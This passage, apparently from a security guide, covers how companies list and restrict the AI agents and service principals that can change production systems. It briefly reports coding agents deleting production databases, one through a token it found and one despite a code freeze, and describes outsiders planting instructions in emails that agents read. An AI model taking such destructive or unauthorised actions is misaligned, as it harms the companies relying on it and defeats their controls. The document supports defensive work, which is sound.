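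On Google Cloud, workloads don't share an agent identity by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for one. Nobody can impersonate an agent identity either, so a team has one fewer indirect route to check than with an ordinary service account. But anyone who can change the agent's code can still control what it does. When an agent acts for a user, the logs record both the agent's identity and the user's.

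Google's agent identities work on its Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run services. An agent that runs elsewhere needs another kind of identity. For outside services, Google provides a vault that holds API keys and other credentials, which the agent accesses with its own identity. This helps the retailer see which agents can use the delivery firm's key, but the delivery firm still can't tell apart two agents that use the same key.

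Companies will have both old and new identities for some time. Microsoft's *Migrate agent-candidate workloads to agent identities* rates the work as high effort because staff must register the agent again, reassign its permissions and test the services that depend on it. It makes sense to start with agents that share an identity and can write to production, because the retailer can't currently trace their actions.

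### Checking the exports against activity logs

Exports show what identities are allowed to do, and logs show what they have done. If a log shows an identity changing production and no export includes it, the team has missed something, perhaps a forgotten cloud account, a supplier's role or a database that nobody mentioned. The team should then export everything from the system that identity belongs to, because other identities there are probably missing too.

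Microsoft logs sign-ins by managed identities separately from those by other service principals, so the team needs to check both logs. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Interpreting SignIn Audit Records for Service Principals* (2025) found that filtering the records by type worked only through a test version of Microsoft's API. Sign-in logs don't show whether an identity changed anything after signing in, so the team also needs logs from the production systems.

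Logs are often incomplete. By default, AWS records administrative actions, such as creating a server or changing a policy, but not writes to stored files or DynamoDB items. Google Cloud also leaves most data access logging off by default. A company that relies on these settings could see an agent's service principal sign in every hour but have no record of it rewriting customer data. The company should turn on detailed logs for its most important systems before running the check, although storing them costs money.

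Dormant identities are the main gap in sign-in logs. Entra keeps sign-in records for 30 days, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. A job that runs once every 90 days has a one-in-three chance of appearing in a 30-day log, and an annual job has about an 8% chance. An identity like the old test application that Midnight Blizzard took over could stay out of the log until an attacker signs in with it.

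Microsoft also reports when each service principal was last used, but its *servicePrincipalSignInActivity resource type* describes this report as a test feature that isn't supported for production use. According to an answer in *How to check if a Microsoft Enterprise app is in use* (2025), on Microsoft's community forum, the report goes back well beyond 30 days. It helps the team confirm that an identity is dormant, but an identity that has never signed in is still easy to overlook.

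Veza classed 38% of all the accounts it analysed, human and software, as dormant. A dormant account may still be able to change production, so the team should never remove an identity from the writer list just because it doesn't appear in the logs.

### Estimating how many writers are missing

A team can use its exports and logs to estimate how many agents and service principals it has, using the same method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists mark one catch, release it, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

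Suppose the permission exports list 180 writers, the logs list 120, and 90 are in both. The exports include 90 of the 120 writers in the logs, or 75%. If they also include 75% of all writers, the total is 180 / 0.75 = 240. Together, the lists contain 180 + 120 − 90 = 210 different writers, so about 30 appear in neither. In general, if the lists contain *a* and *b* writers and have *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*.

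Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. The 95% range for the total is about 222 to 257, so about 12 to 47 writers are missing.

The calculation works best for direct writers. An agent that could read the billing service's credential but never has will not appear in the logs as a writer. Finding more direct writers also helps find such agents, because each direct writer gives the backward search another starting point.

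The method assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a writer in the logs is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the exports. This is often untrue. A well-run cloud account tends to have good permission records and good logs, while a forgotten database has neither. The lists then share more writers than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low. If the retailer had 300 writers, independent lists of 180 and 120 would share about 72. If they shared 90 because both covered the same well-run systems, the team would estimate that 30 writers were missing when 90 were.

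The estimate can also be too high. If the exports mainly contain the company's own identities and the logs mainly contain those of suppliers, the lists will have fewer writers in common. An overlap of 75 would give a total of 288. But underestimates seem more likely in practice, because neglected systems tend to be missing from every list.

The estimate can still be correct when the logs miss every dormant writer, as long as the exports include the same share of dormant writers as of active ones. Suppose the 240 writers consist of 160 active and 80 dormant ones, and the exports include 75% of each group, or 120 active and 60 dormant writers. The logs show 120 of the active writers, 90 of which are also in the exports, and the formula correctly gives 240. If there were actually 120 dormant writers and the exports still included only 60, because old systems have worse records, the true total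 would be 280. The formula would still give 240, and 70 writers would be missing from both sources instead of 30.

Bad joins also affect the estimate. If the team misses that ten identities in the logs are already in the exports, the overlap falls from 90 to 80 and the estimate rises to 270. Three agents that share one key look like one writer in the logs, so the team should run the calculation on identities and count the agents behind them separately. Both lists should also cover the same period, or identities that the company created or deleted in between will look like gaps.

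To test the list, the team could choose ten systems at random, including some that nobody has exported, and search by hand for every identity that can change them. If it finds 20 identities and only 14 are on the list, coverage of those systems is 70%. Ten systems are too few for a precise figure, but they may reveal a category of identity that the exports and the logs both miss.

### Why published ratios differ

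Companies that sell security products often publish the ratio of non-human to human identities. Cabra gives 144 to 1, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109 to 1, and Veza gives 17 to 1. The averages in Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) work out at about 45 to 1, or 35 to 1 after removing outliers.

| Publisher | Ratio | Where the figure comes from | Implied number for a company with 1,000 staff |
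|---|---|---|---|
| Cabra, for Entro | 144 to 1 | 27 million non-human identities, from Entro's customers, first half of 2025 | 144,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 to 1 | Survey of 2,930 security decision-makers, March and April 2026 | 109,000 |
| Sysdig | 35 to 1 | Cloud accounts, leaving out 11% of organisations | 35,000 |
| Veza | 17 to 1 | Millions of identities at large companies | 17,000 |

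The figures differ partly because the publishers count different things. Palo Alto Networks includes secrets, certificates and tokens as well as accounts, so a service account with three keys could count as four identities instead of one. Its figure of 109 per human also includes 79 AI agents. Without them, it would be 30, close to Sysdig's 35. The 79 came from asking people, mostly senior managers or executives, few of whom are likely to have counted their agents.

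Counting humans isn't simple either. Sysdig found up to 67 times as many "users" in Azure as in other clouds, because Azure added a user each time somebody signed in to a new application. An employee with six Microsoft Office applications counted as seven users. Nearly 15% of organisations had no human users in their cloud accounts because staff signed in through an outside service, which made their ratio of non-human to human users infinite.

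A few extreme cases can also distort an average. One organisation in Sysdig's data had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. Before removing outliers, Sysdig found an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts, and described this as a "40,000x difference". It then announced in a press release that machine identities outnumber humans "40,000 to 1". Sysdig seems to have subtracted the averages, which gives 40,690, instead of dividing them, which gives a ratio of about 45 to 1.

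Growth rates have the same weaknesses. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* reports that Entro's ratio rose from 92:1 to 144:1 in a year. Some of the increase is probably real, but Entro's mix of customers may also have changed.

The retailer can't use any of these ratios to work out how many production writers it has. Veza reports that 0.01% of non-human identities control 80% of cloud permissions, while Cabra reports that 5.5% of those on AWS have administrator privileges. A company with 100,000 such identities would have ten that control 80% of permissions by the first figure and about 5,500 administrators by the second, so the vendors must be measuring different things.

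### What surveys show about visibility

The 21.9% figure for organisations that treat agents as independent identities comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. Shadow AI Watch reports that Gravitee surveyed 750 executives and, separately, 919 technical staff. It also describes the 45.6% more narrowly than Otsuka and colleagues do, as the share of teams that rely on shared API keys when agents authenticate to one another. A company could do that and still give each agent its own identity for signing in to production, so the 45.6% is weaker evidence about production access than it first appears.

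Other surveys cover whether organisations have an inventory of their agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by Strata, an identity company, 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents and 32% relied on records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, and 8% had none. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the 300-plus security executives surveyed could confidently say where their agents were.

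Answers also differ between executives and the people doing the work. CIO Influence reports that a survey by ManageEngine, a maker of IT management software, found that 80% of top leaders believed their company tracked dormant or orphaned machine accounts, but barely half of practitioners agreed. Palo Alto Networks found that 54% of top executives thought their company was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, but 61% of the people doing the work disagreed.

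These surveys measure companies' practices and confidence, not the share of their agents that they have listed. A company could honestly report having a real-time registry even if half its agents were never registered. Comparing exports with logs is less convenient than a survey, but it gives the company a figure for that share in its own systems.

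## What each entry records and how the list stays current

After finding an AI agent or service principal that can change production systems, the team has to record enough for someone else to act on, perhaps during an attack. The team also needs a way to notice when the entry is no longer accurate.

### An entry for a support agent

The entry below is for the small software company's support agent, which can change the billing database only by reading the billing service's credential from a secret store. The details are made up, and a real entry would give people's names.

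| Field | Entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "support-agent", with its ID in the company's directory | Which account to search for in logs and permission settings |
| Agents using it | The support-desk agent only | What else stops working if staff disable the identity |
| Owner | The support manager, with a platform engineer as deputy | Whom to call, and who answers for the access |
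| Purpose | Answers customers' questions about their invoices | Whether the access exceeds the job |
| Production resources it can change | Every record in the billing database | How closely to guard the identity |
| Path, if indirect | Reads the billing service's credential, then signs in as the billing service (two steps) | Which link to cut |
| Credential and expiry | Certificate, expires 1 March 2027 | When to replace it, and how long a stolen copy would work |
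| Last use | Signed in on 4 December 2026; no record of it reading the billing credential | Whether anything would break if it lost the access |
| Untrusted material it reads | Customers' emails and attachments | Whether an outsider could mislead it without a credential |
| How to revoke it | Disable the identity, then replace the billing service's credential | What to do first in an attack |
| Last check | 1 December 2026, against live permissions | Whether to trust the rest of the entry |

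The revocation instructions should explain how to disable the agent and how to replace any credentials it could reveal. The second part is easy to leave out. If an attacker has already tricked the agent into revealing a billing service's credential, disabling the agent won't stop the attacker from signing in as that service. Replacing the credential may interrupt billing until the service has the new one, so the instructions should also list whom to warn.

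Each entry should also specify who can disable the agent and who can turn it back on. In Entra, an agent's sponsor can disable it, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Disabling a blueprint stops every agent created from it, and if other companies use the same blueprint, disabling it globally can break their agents too.

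"Last use" covers both the date an identity last signed in and the date it last used a particular permission. The support agent signs in every day, but if it has never read the billing credential, the company can probably remove the agent's access to the secret store safely. Either date can take some work to find. Microsoft logs requests from agent identities to its Graph interface as ordinary application requests, so the team has to match them with sign-in logs to tell which came from agents.

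The stated purpose should be specific enough for a reviewer to question access that doesn't fit it. "Customer support" could justify almost any access, but an agent that answers questions about invoices has no obvious reason to delete them.

An identity may have several credentials, and its entry needs an expiry date for each. Cloud Security Alliance's *Defining Non-Human Identity* (2026) recommends attaching ownership and permissions to the identity, and replacement and renewal rules to the credential. A team that makes a separate entry for every key would have to correct several entries whenever an owner left.

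### Proposed registries and agent cards

Companies mostly have to design this record themselves. According to *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026), NIST's guidance on generative AI risks leaves organisations to work out their own registry and process for removing agents' access. Several other papers from 2026 propose formats for the record.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other specialists at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives involved in governing AI. They report that nearly all the practitioners agreed a company needs a registry showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. One practitioner said companies have to start with such a catalog.

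That agreement comes from the interviews. The survey figures in the paper concern other safeguards. Of the executives surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their study is reasonable evidence that people who manage many agents want a registry, but it didn't test whether a registry prevents incidents.

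They also propose an "agent card" for each agent, listing its owner, developer, tools, expected behaviour and degree of autonomy, along with "evidence of least privilege". The last item addresses agents that run with their creators' access. A practitioner in healthcare worried that somebody who can see patients' records might share such an agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see them. Sharing an agent could also pass on permission to delete records.

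For a writer list, the best evidence of least privilege would be the date each agent last used each permission it holds. An owner's assurance that the access is appropriate is much weaker evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a program that only reads with a token that can also write, and nobody ever notices the unused write permission.

The proposals differ in how well they would capture indirect access. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes a registry that records each AI identity's owner, purpose, creation date, access grants, associated systems and next review date. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests a simpler one-page charter for each agent in small and medium-sized companies, which includes its data sources, its allowed and forbidden actions, and how to shut it down. Koch and Wellbrock's paper is conceptual,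 and they say the framework still needs testing.

Neither format would necessarily show that the support agent can change the billing database. The agent's access grants list only a secret store, and a charter could forbid "editing invoices" without anything preventing the agent from doing it. Elsayed and Jones would add a graph of each agent's connections to tools and other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends a record closer to the writer list, covering the tools an agent can call, the data that can influence it, the agents it can create and the person accountable for it. A team would still have to add the credentials that the agent can read.

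In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials*, Roy Katmor, whose company Orchid sells identity software, recommends recording what an agent does as well as what it is allowed to do. A reviewer can then compare its actions with what the company approved.

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, want the registry to control agents as well as describe them. An agent starts as a draft and becomes "published" only after it passes quality tests and a person approves it. Other agents can't find it through the registry until then. If its last test was more than seven days ago, the system tests it again and demotes it if it fails. They tried this with six human-resources agents and simulated data. No agent went seven days without a test, so Kang and Wang backdated some records to check that the system would flag them.

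The seven-day limit is worth copying, but quality scores are little help in judging what an agent could damage. The paper's sample record lists four tools, including a payroll calculator, without the permissions behind them. A status field can also be wrong. One agent in the paper scored 0.80 for correctness in its first test, below the stated minimum of 0.90, but the results still mark it as a pass. An entry should keep the evidence for its status so that someone can catch such a mismatch.

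Surapani and colleagues use four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. Keeping retired entries makes the list longer, but an investigator may need to know what an identity was able to change in March, even if the company deleted that identity in April.

### How entries go out of date

A list can become wrong without anybody making a mistake, because teams create new agents and some companies let anyone do so. Entra has a setting that lets every user in the organisation create a blueprint. The Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), co-published with the identity company Oasis Security, reports that 78% of surveyed organisations lacked policies for creating AI identities.

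Existing entries change too. An administrator may add a permission to fix an urgent problem and never remove it. A company may replace its deployment system but leave the old system's identity with access to production, as in one of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples.

An agent's tools can change without any new code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that the company approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments. The operator of an outside tool server can also change what its tools do without any change to the agent's settings.

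Owners leave or change jobs. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without automated notices, a departing sponsor's agents transfer silently. The agent's listed sponsor would then be a current employee who may never have heard of it.

Sometimes the supplier changes an agent's identity. Companies used to have to recreate older Copilot Studio agents by hand to give them Entra agent identities. Microsoft began rolling out a self-service migration in August 2026 and started migrating agents automatically in September. An entry for one of these agents may now point to a service principal that the agent no longer uses.

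Suppose 5% of entries change each week, each entry is equally likely to change in any week, and nobody updates the list between reviews. After one week, 95% of entries are still correct. After two weeks the share is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and after a 13-week review cycle it is 0.95^13, or about 51%. In general, if a share *r* of entries changes each week, the share still correct after *t* weeks is (1 − *r*)^*t*.

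| Entries that change each week | Still right after 4 weeks | After 13 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 88% | 59% |
| 2% | 92% | 77% | 35% |
| 5% | 81% | 51% | 7% |
| 10% | 66% | 25% | under 1% |

The 5% rate is an assumption, but a company can measure its own by comparing two exports taken a week apart. The formula underestimates how much of the list is still right if the same few entries keep changing. On a list of 200, a 5% rate means ten changes a week. If the same ten entries change every time, 95% of the list is still right after 13 weeks.

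The estimate is also too optimistic because it ignores writers that have no entry. If four new writers appear each week and no old ones disappear, the list is missing 52 by the end of the cycle. About 103 of the original 200 entries are still right, so the list correctly describes only about 41% of the 252 writers.

### Updating the list from change events

Directories, cloud accounts and code hosts can log most permission changes as they happen. A program can use those events to update the list:

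1. Receive an event, such as a new role assignment or a credential added to an application.
2. Add the matching edge to the graph of identities and resources.
3. If the edge leads to a production resource or a known writer, add the agent or service principal at its start to the list, unless it is there already.
4. Search backwards from that identity for others that can act as it.
5. Ask the owner to supply the purpose and anything else the program can't look up.

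A new edge can only add writers, so the program can handle it immediately. Removing an edge is harder because an identity that used it may still have another path to production. The full backward search is quick, so the simplest solution is to rerun it every night.

Some changes produce no permission event. If an engineer saves a credential in a file that another program can read, the logs will record at most a file edit. The team therefore still needs regular exports and searches for exposed credentials. To catch changed tools, the team can save each tool's description when it approves an agent and compare that description with the current version daily.

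Partial automation still helps a lot. If event-based updates record nine in ten changes, the rate of unrecorded change falls from 5% to 0.5% a week, and about 94% of entries are correct after 13 weeks.

### Registration before credentials

A company can avoid searching for new agents by issuing credentials only to agents that already have an entry. Kurtz and Krawiecka would require a business justification, a named owner, access limited to the minimum needed, a security review and a registry entry before anyone deploys an AI identity.

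In Entra, administrators can turn off the setting that lets any user create blueprints, so that only two administrative roles can create them. They could give one of those roles to an internal service that creates each blueprint and its list entry together. The service would be a powerful identity and would need its own entry.

Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures lead people to create agents outside the approved process, and they recommend making that process easier than the alternatives. A developer who can get a working credential in five minutes by filling in three boxes has little reason to borrow a colleague's key. The boxes could be the agent's owner, its purpose and any outside material it will read. Most of the other details can come from the company's systems, and Elsayed and Jones similarly suggest generating agent cards from the platforms where agents run.

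Registration can't control credentials that already exist. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it found in a file, so a check on new credentials would not have stopped it.

### Expiry by default

An entry can also have an end date, after which the identity loses its access unless somebody renews it, so a forgotten identity doesn't keep write access indefinitely. Microsoft offers time-limited "access packages", which bundle an agent's permissions into one approval. The agent's owner or sponsor can request a package, and so can the agent itself. A person should approve these requests, because an attacker who has misled an agent could otherwise get it to extend its own access.

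Microsoft is also testing a policy that, by default, notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without use, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The year between disabling and deletion gives people time to notice that something has stopped working.

A 90-day inactivity limit can still disable an agent that the company needs. An agent that runs on the first day of each quarter goes 92 days between 1 July and 1 October, so the policy would disable it two days before its next run. The entry should record how often such an agent runs so that the team can set a longer limit. The limit also won't flag an agent that runs every hour for a project nobody cares about any more, so the company has to ask the owner whether that agent is still needed.

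### Why staff account reviews don't work here

Many companies review staff accounts by periodically sending managers a list of their teams' access, and they make other changes when people are hired, transfer or resign. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that software identities don't follow this pattern, because they are created when somebody deploys a program, starts a server or runs an agent. The personnel system therefore has no event that would remove a program's access.

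Managers also know their staff, so a warehouse manager can easily judge whether a colleague still needs the stock system. The same manager may have no idea what a service principal called "svc-sync-02" does. If removing its access might stop deliveries, the manager is safer approving it, even though that is not the safe choice for the company.

The review should therefore show the owner what the identity can actually change and ask whether the business still needs it, whether its purpose has changed, and whether it reads anything new. Owners are good at answering these questions but can be wrong about permissions, as PocketOS's staff were about their token. Kurtz and Krawiecka would combine the owner's confirmation with an automated analysis of the identity's behaviour.

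The team also has to act if the owner doesn't reply. Microsoft's preview policies for agents can require sponsors to reconfirm an agent periodically, and can act against the agent after a grace period. If an agent or service principal runs the payment system, the team should phone somebody before disabling anything.

Personnel records still help keep the owner field current. When one of an agent's sponsors leaves, Microsoft can automatically email the other sponsors and transfer the sponsorship to the departing sponsor's manager. The manager should have to accept the agent or pass it to somebody who understands it.

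### Agents that exist for minutes

Some agents finish their work and disappear long before anybody could review them. A check every 13 weeks, or 131,040 minutes, has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of finding an agent that exists for ten minutes. An hourly scan would miss five out of six such agents.

For short-lived agents, the list should name the template or role that creates them, such as an Entra blueprint, an AWS role or a Kubernetes workload definition. Listing each agent would add too many entries, since a company that always has 40 ten-minute agents running creates 5,760 of them a day. The entry records the most that any agent from the template can do, what can start one, and how long each may run. Microsoft advises planning a blueprint's permissions and metadata before deploying agents from it, which is also the best time to write the entry.

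This works only if the agents have no access beyond what the template gives them. An Entra agent inherits permissions from its blueprint but can also receive others individually. If it gains write access this way, it needs its own entry. The company also has to list any software that can start an agent from the template and tell it what to do, because that software has indirect write access even if it can't sign in as the agent.

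The logs should still record each individual agent's ID along with its template's ID. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a suspicious deletion may have only the ID of an agent that stopped existing eight minutes later.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends revoking access when the task or workload ends, because periodic reviews may miss short-lived identities (reported in Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Amid Rise of AI Agents, Advice for Dealing with 'Non-Human Identities'*, 2026). The company should revoke the agent's tokens and API keys, and any permissions the agent passed to other agents.

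### Protecting the list

A complete writer list would be very useful to an attacker because it shows which identities give access to the billing database, which of them read email from strangers, and which have had no owner since the spring. If stolen, it could save them much of the searching that the models had to do in AISI's test.

Keeping identities' names secret would achieve little, because Microsoft lets anyone with an Entra user account view the organisation's agent identities, even without an administrative role. The paths, untrusted inputs and gaps need more protection because they take considerable work to compile.

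The security team and incident responders need to read the whole list. Owners need their own entries, including the paths that run through their identities, and auditors usually need only totals and a sample. The list should never contain credentials. If the team used keyed hashes to find copies of the same secret, it should store the key somewhere else.

An attacker might edit the list, perhaps by deleting the entry for a stolen identity or marking it as reviewed. Few people should be able to change entries, and the company should keep a history of changes that those people can't alter. It should also keep a recent copy of the list outside its normal sign-in system, since staff may need the revocation instructions when that system is down or under an attacker's control.

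The tool that compiles the list can easily become one of the most dangerous identities on it. It has to read permission settings everywhere, and a hurried administrator may give it a broad read-only role that also covers secrets. The team can limit the damage in several ways:

- Give the tool a separate identity on each platform, so that a thief who steals one credential can't read everything.
- Allow it to read permissions and the names of secrets, but not their values.
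- Have each collector send its results to a central store that has no access back to the platforms.
- Run searches that must read secrets as separate jobs, with access that ends when the job does.

Developers sometimes type passwords into Kubernetes workload definitions, so even access limited to reading those definitions needs checking. If the tool that maintains the list can read any credential that can be used to reach production, the list should include that tool.

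Identities that fail a review should be disabled by a separate service, not by the tool that maintains the list. That tool only reads production systems, and letting it disable identities would also let it change them. For example, it could stop the company from billing by disabling the billing service's identity. The separate service should have a limit on how many identities it can disable in an hour without a person's approval.

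### Measuring the list's quality

According to Virtualization & Cloud Review, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends dashboards that show inventory coverage, ownership and how regularly a company replaces credentials. Ownership is the easiest of these to measure and to inflate. Suppose 190 of 200 entries, or 95%, have an owner's name. If the owners of 12 of those entries have left, only 89% have a current owner. If only 150 entries have a current owner who has confirmed responsibility in the last 13 weeks, the share with a confirmed owner is 75%. The last figure is the most useful, because a company could raise the first to 100% simply by naming the head of IT as the owner of every entry. Rencore, which sells governance software, includes a count of deactivated owners in the data it collects on each agent identity.

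The date of the last check should be when the team last compared the entry with live permissions, because opening an entry doesn't show that it is still correct. Averages can hide neglected entries. If the team checked 180 entries yesterday and hasn't checked the other 20 for two years, the median time since the last check is one day and the mean is 74 days. It is clearer to report that 20 entries are overdue for a check and how many of those can change the company's most important systems.

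The third measure is the number of writers found to be missing from the list, whether through an incident, a log or an engineer's chance remark. The coverage estimate from comparing exports with logs, by contrast, suggests how many are still missing. A rising count may mean that the list is getting worse or that people are searching harder, so the team should also record how long each writer had access before anyone listed it. If that delay falls from 200 days to two, the updates are working, even if the count has gone up.

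## How defenders rank entries and reduce their access

A list of everything that can change production improves security only if somebody uses it to remove access or watch what remains. A company with 200 entries can't deal with them all in a week, so it makes sense to start with the identities that an attacker is most likely to compromise and that could do the most damage.

### Ranking the five writers

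An attacker has a better chance against an identity that reads messages from strangers, because one misleading message may be enough to misdirect it. Long-lived credentials also raise the risk, since a key copied from an old build log may still work a year later. The risk is also higher when a supplier holds credentials on the company's behalf, as Drift did.

The damage an identity can do depends on what it can reach and whether the company can undo its changes. Staff can correct a wrong price on a website in minutes, but they often can't recall a payment. They can restore a deleted database if they have usable backups and the same identity hasn't deleted those too.

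The small software company from the earlier example has five production writers. Suppose its support agent reads email from anyone and its coding agent reads problem reports from customers. An outside supplier runs the directory application, using a key that lasts two years. The billing service and the deployer read nothing from outsiders, and their credentials change every day. The team might estimate the risks like this:

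| Writer | Yearly chance that an attack starts there | Cost of an attack | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 4% | £500,000 | £20,000 |
| Directory application | 1% | £600,000 | £6,000 |
| Billing service | 0.5% | £500,000 | £2,500 |
| Coding agent | 2% | £100,000 | £2,000 |
| Deployer | 0.5% | £100,000 | £500 |

The chance assigned to each identity covers only attacks that begin with that identity. Otherwise, an attack in which someone misled the support agent and then used the billing service's credential would be counted twice.

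The numbers are guesses, but most of the ranking doesn't depend on their exact values. The support agent and the billing service can do the same damage to the billing database, but the agent is more exposed, so it ranks higher. The team can rank seven of the ten pairs this way, because in each of them one identity is at least as exposed as the other and can do at least as much damage.

The guesses matter for the other three pairs: the directory application versus each of the two agents, and the billing service versus the coding agent. The directory application would rank first if its yearly chance were above about 3.3%, which is plausible for a supplier with a two-year key. The team should spend its time on those comparisons rather than on whether the deployer's risk is 0.5% or 0.4%.

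### What published scores rest on

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, has a scoring scheme for vulnerabilities in AI agents. It starts with a flaw's ordinary severity score, *B*, which runs from 0 to 10 under the widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It then adds an uplift, *U*, for the agent's abilities and multiplies the total by a mitigation factor, *M*:

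*U* = (10 − *B*) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

Score = (*B* + *U*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can change its own code. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither is known to exist. *M* is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

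One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps administrative credentials from an earlier session. The flaw has a baseline of 8.7 and the factors add up to 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0. Without mitigations the score is 9.7, which OWASP classes as Critical. With strong mitigations it would be 6.5, or Medium.

The weights are based on judgment. All ten factors count equally, so long-term memory adds as much to the score as the freedom to change production without approval. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that the scheme's designers agreed on, and plans to calibrate it when companies report how well their mitigations work.

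An optimistic view of the mitigations can outweigh everything the assessor has recorded about the agent. If the assessor considers the mitigations strong, even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 drops to 6.7, which is Medium. For a flaw with a baseline of 9.4, all ten factors together can add at most 0.6.

The scheme also scores flaws, whereas a writer list contains identities. The directory application works as its supplier designed it, so it may have no flaw to score, yet it can take over every other identity in the company. OWASP's factors are still a useful checklist for agents. Its advice on flaws with a low baseline and a large uplift also suits a writer list, because it recommends prioritizing limits on the agent's tools and autonomy over the patch.

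Identity Atlas' *AI Agent Identities* describes a tool that scores service principals and agents directly. Every non-human identity gets 8 points for having no human in the loop, an AI agent gets 5 more, and a managed identity gets 3 more. Active use in production adds another 5. The documentation doesn't explain these values. Every entry on a writer list gets the 8 points, so they don't help rank it. The points for active use also leave dormant identities with lower scores, although the test application that Midnight Blizzard took over was an old one. The tool adds points for some risky permissions, such as access to mailboxes, and a team that uses it should check whether those include permission to add credentials to other identities.

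### Deleting identities and unused permissions

Defenders start by deleting identities that nothing needs, because nobody has to guard a deleted identity. Confirming that nothing needs an identity is harder. Disabling it for a while is a safer test than asking staff whether anything depends on it, since they can turn it back on in a minute if, for example, a report fails to arrive.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) suggests giving an AI model read access to a company's code and traffic logs so that it can list the services nobody calls and explain what removing each one would affect. The same approach should work for identities. However, the model may find credentials in the code, and if it does, it also belongs on the writer list.

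Next, the team removes permissions that an identity doesn't use. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting each agent to the exact resources, operations and times it needs, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. For example, PocketOS needed its token to manage web domains, but the token also had an unneeded permission to delete storage.

Some platforms don't offer a permission limited to the one operation an agent needs, such as adding a domain. The company can then write a small service that holds the broad permission but performs only that operation, and let the agent call the service. The agent can still change production indirectly, but the worst it can do is add the wrong domain.

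These limits have to apply outside the model. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze because the freeze was only an instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act imply controlling an agent's privileges in the surrounding system. It also concludes that a provider's most basic task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A company legally required to produce this inventory could also use it to check its writer list.

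### Splitting reading from writing

The retailer could divide its support agent's work between two programs. One reads the customer's message and fills in a form with a customer number and a new address. The other has write access but receives only the completed form.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of division, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what passes between them. A customer who tricks the reading agent might still get it to enter a false address, but the writing program can't delete the customer table because the form has no field for that. The writing program can also check that the customer number belongs to the person who sent the message, which stops one customer from changing another's address.

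The protection disappears if the form has a free-text field and the second program is also an AI agent, because the planted instruction can pass through that field. An ordinary script is a better choice for the second program, although the retailer's customers will have to wait for a person if they have an unusual request.

### Cutting the list from five writers to two

Three of the software company's five writers can change production only through another identity. The company can close each of those paths:

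- The support agent needs to see invoices but has no need for the billing service's credential. The company removes its access to the secret store and gives it a read-only copy of the invoices.
- The company moves the coding agent to test suites and prototypes, in repositories that the deployer doesn't install from.
- The company limits the directory application to identities that the application created itself, which excludes the other five.

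| Paths closed | Writers left |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Support agent's | 4 |
| Support agent's and coding agent's | 3 |
| All three | 2 (the billing service and the deployer) |

The company should also replace the billing service's credential, in case somebody copied it while the support agent could read it. Based on the earlier guesses, the expected yearly loss falls from £31,000 to £3,000.

A team that blocks only some of an entry's paths to production may wrongly conclude that it has removed the entry's access. Suppose the team had started with the directory application and only stopped it from adding credentials to the billing service and the deployer. The list would still have five writers, because the application could add a credential to the support agent, sign in as the agent and read the billing credential. The team would find this remaining path by rerunning the backward search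 after each change.

If the company wants to keep the coding agent working on its website, it could require an engineer to approve every change. The agent would stay on the list, which would still have three writers. Removing the agent's permission to merge code and having an engineer merge its proposals would provide the same protection, because the website's safety would still depend on the engineer noticing a bad change.

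Suppose the engineer misses one harmful change in ten. An attacker who gets the agent to propose ten of them has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one into production. The engineer would probably become suspicious after catching the first, so the figure is too high for clumsy attacks. But an attacker could bury one harmful line in a long, useful change. If the deployer never installs the agent's code, the number of attempts makes no difference.

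### Isolating services by identity

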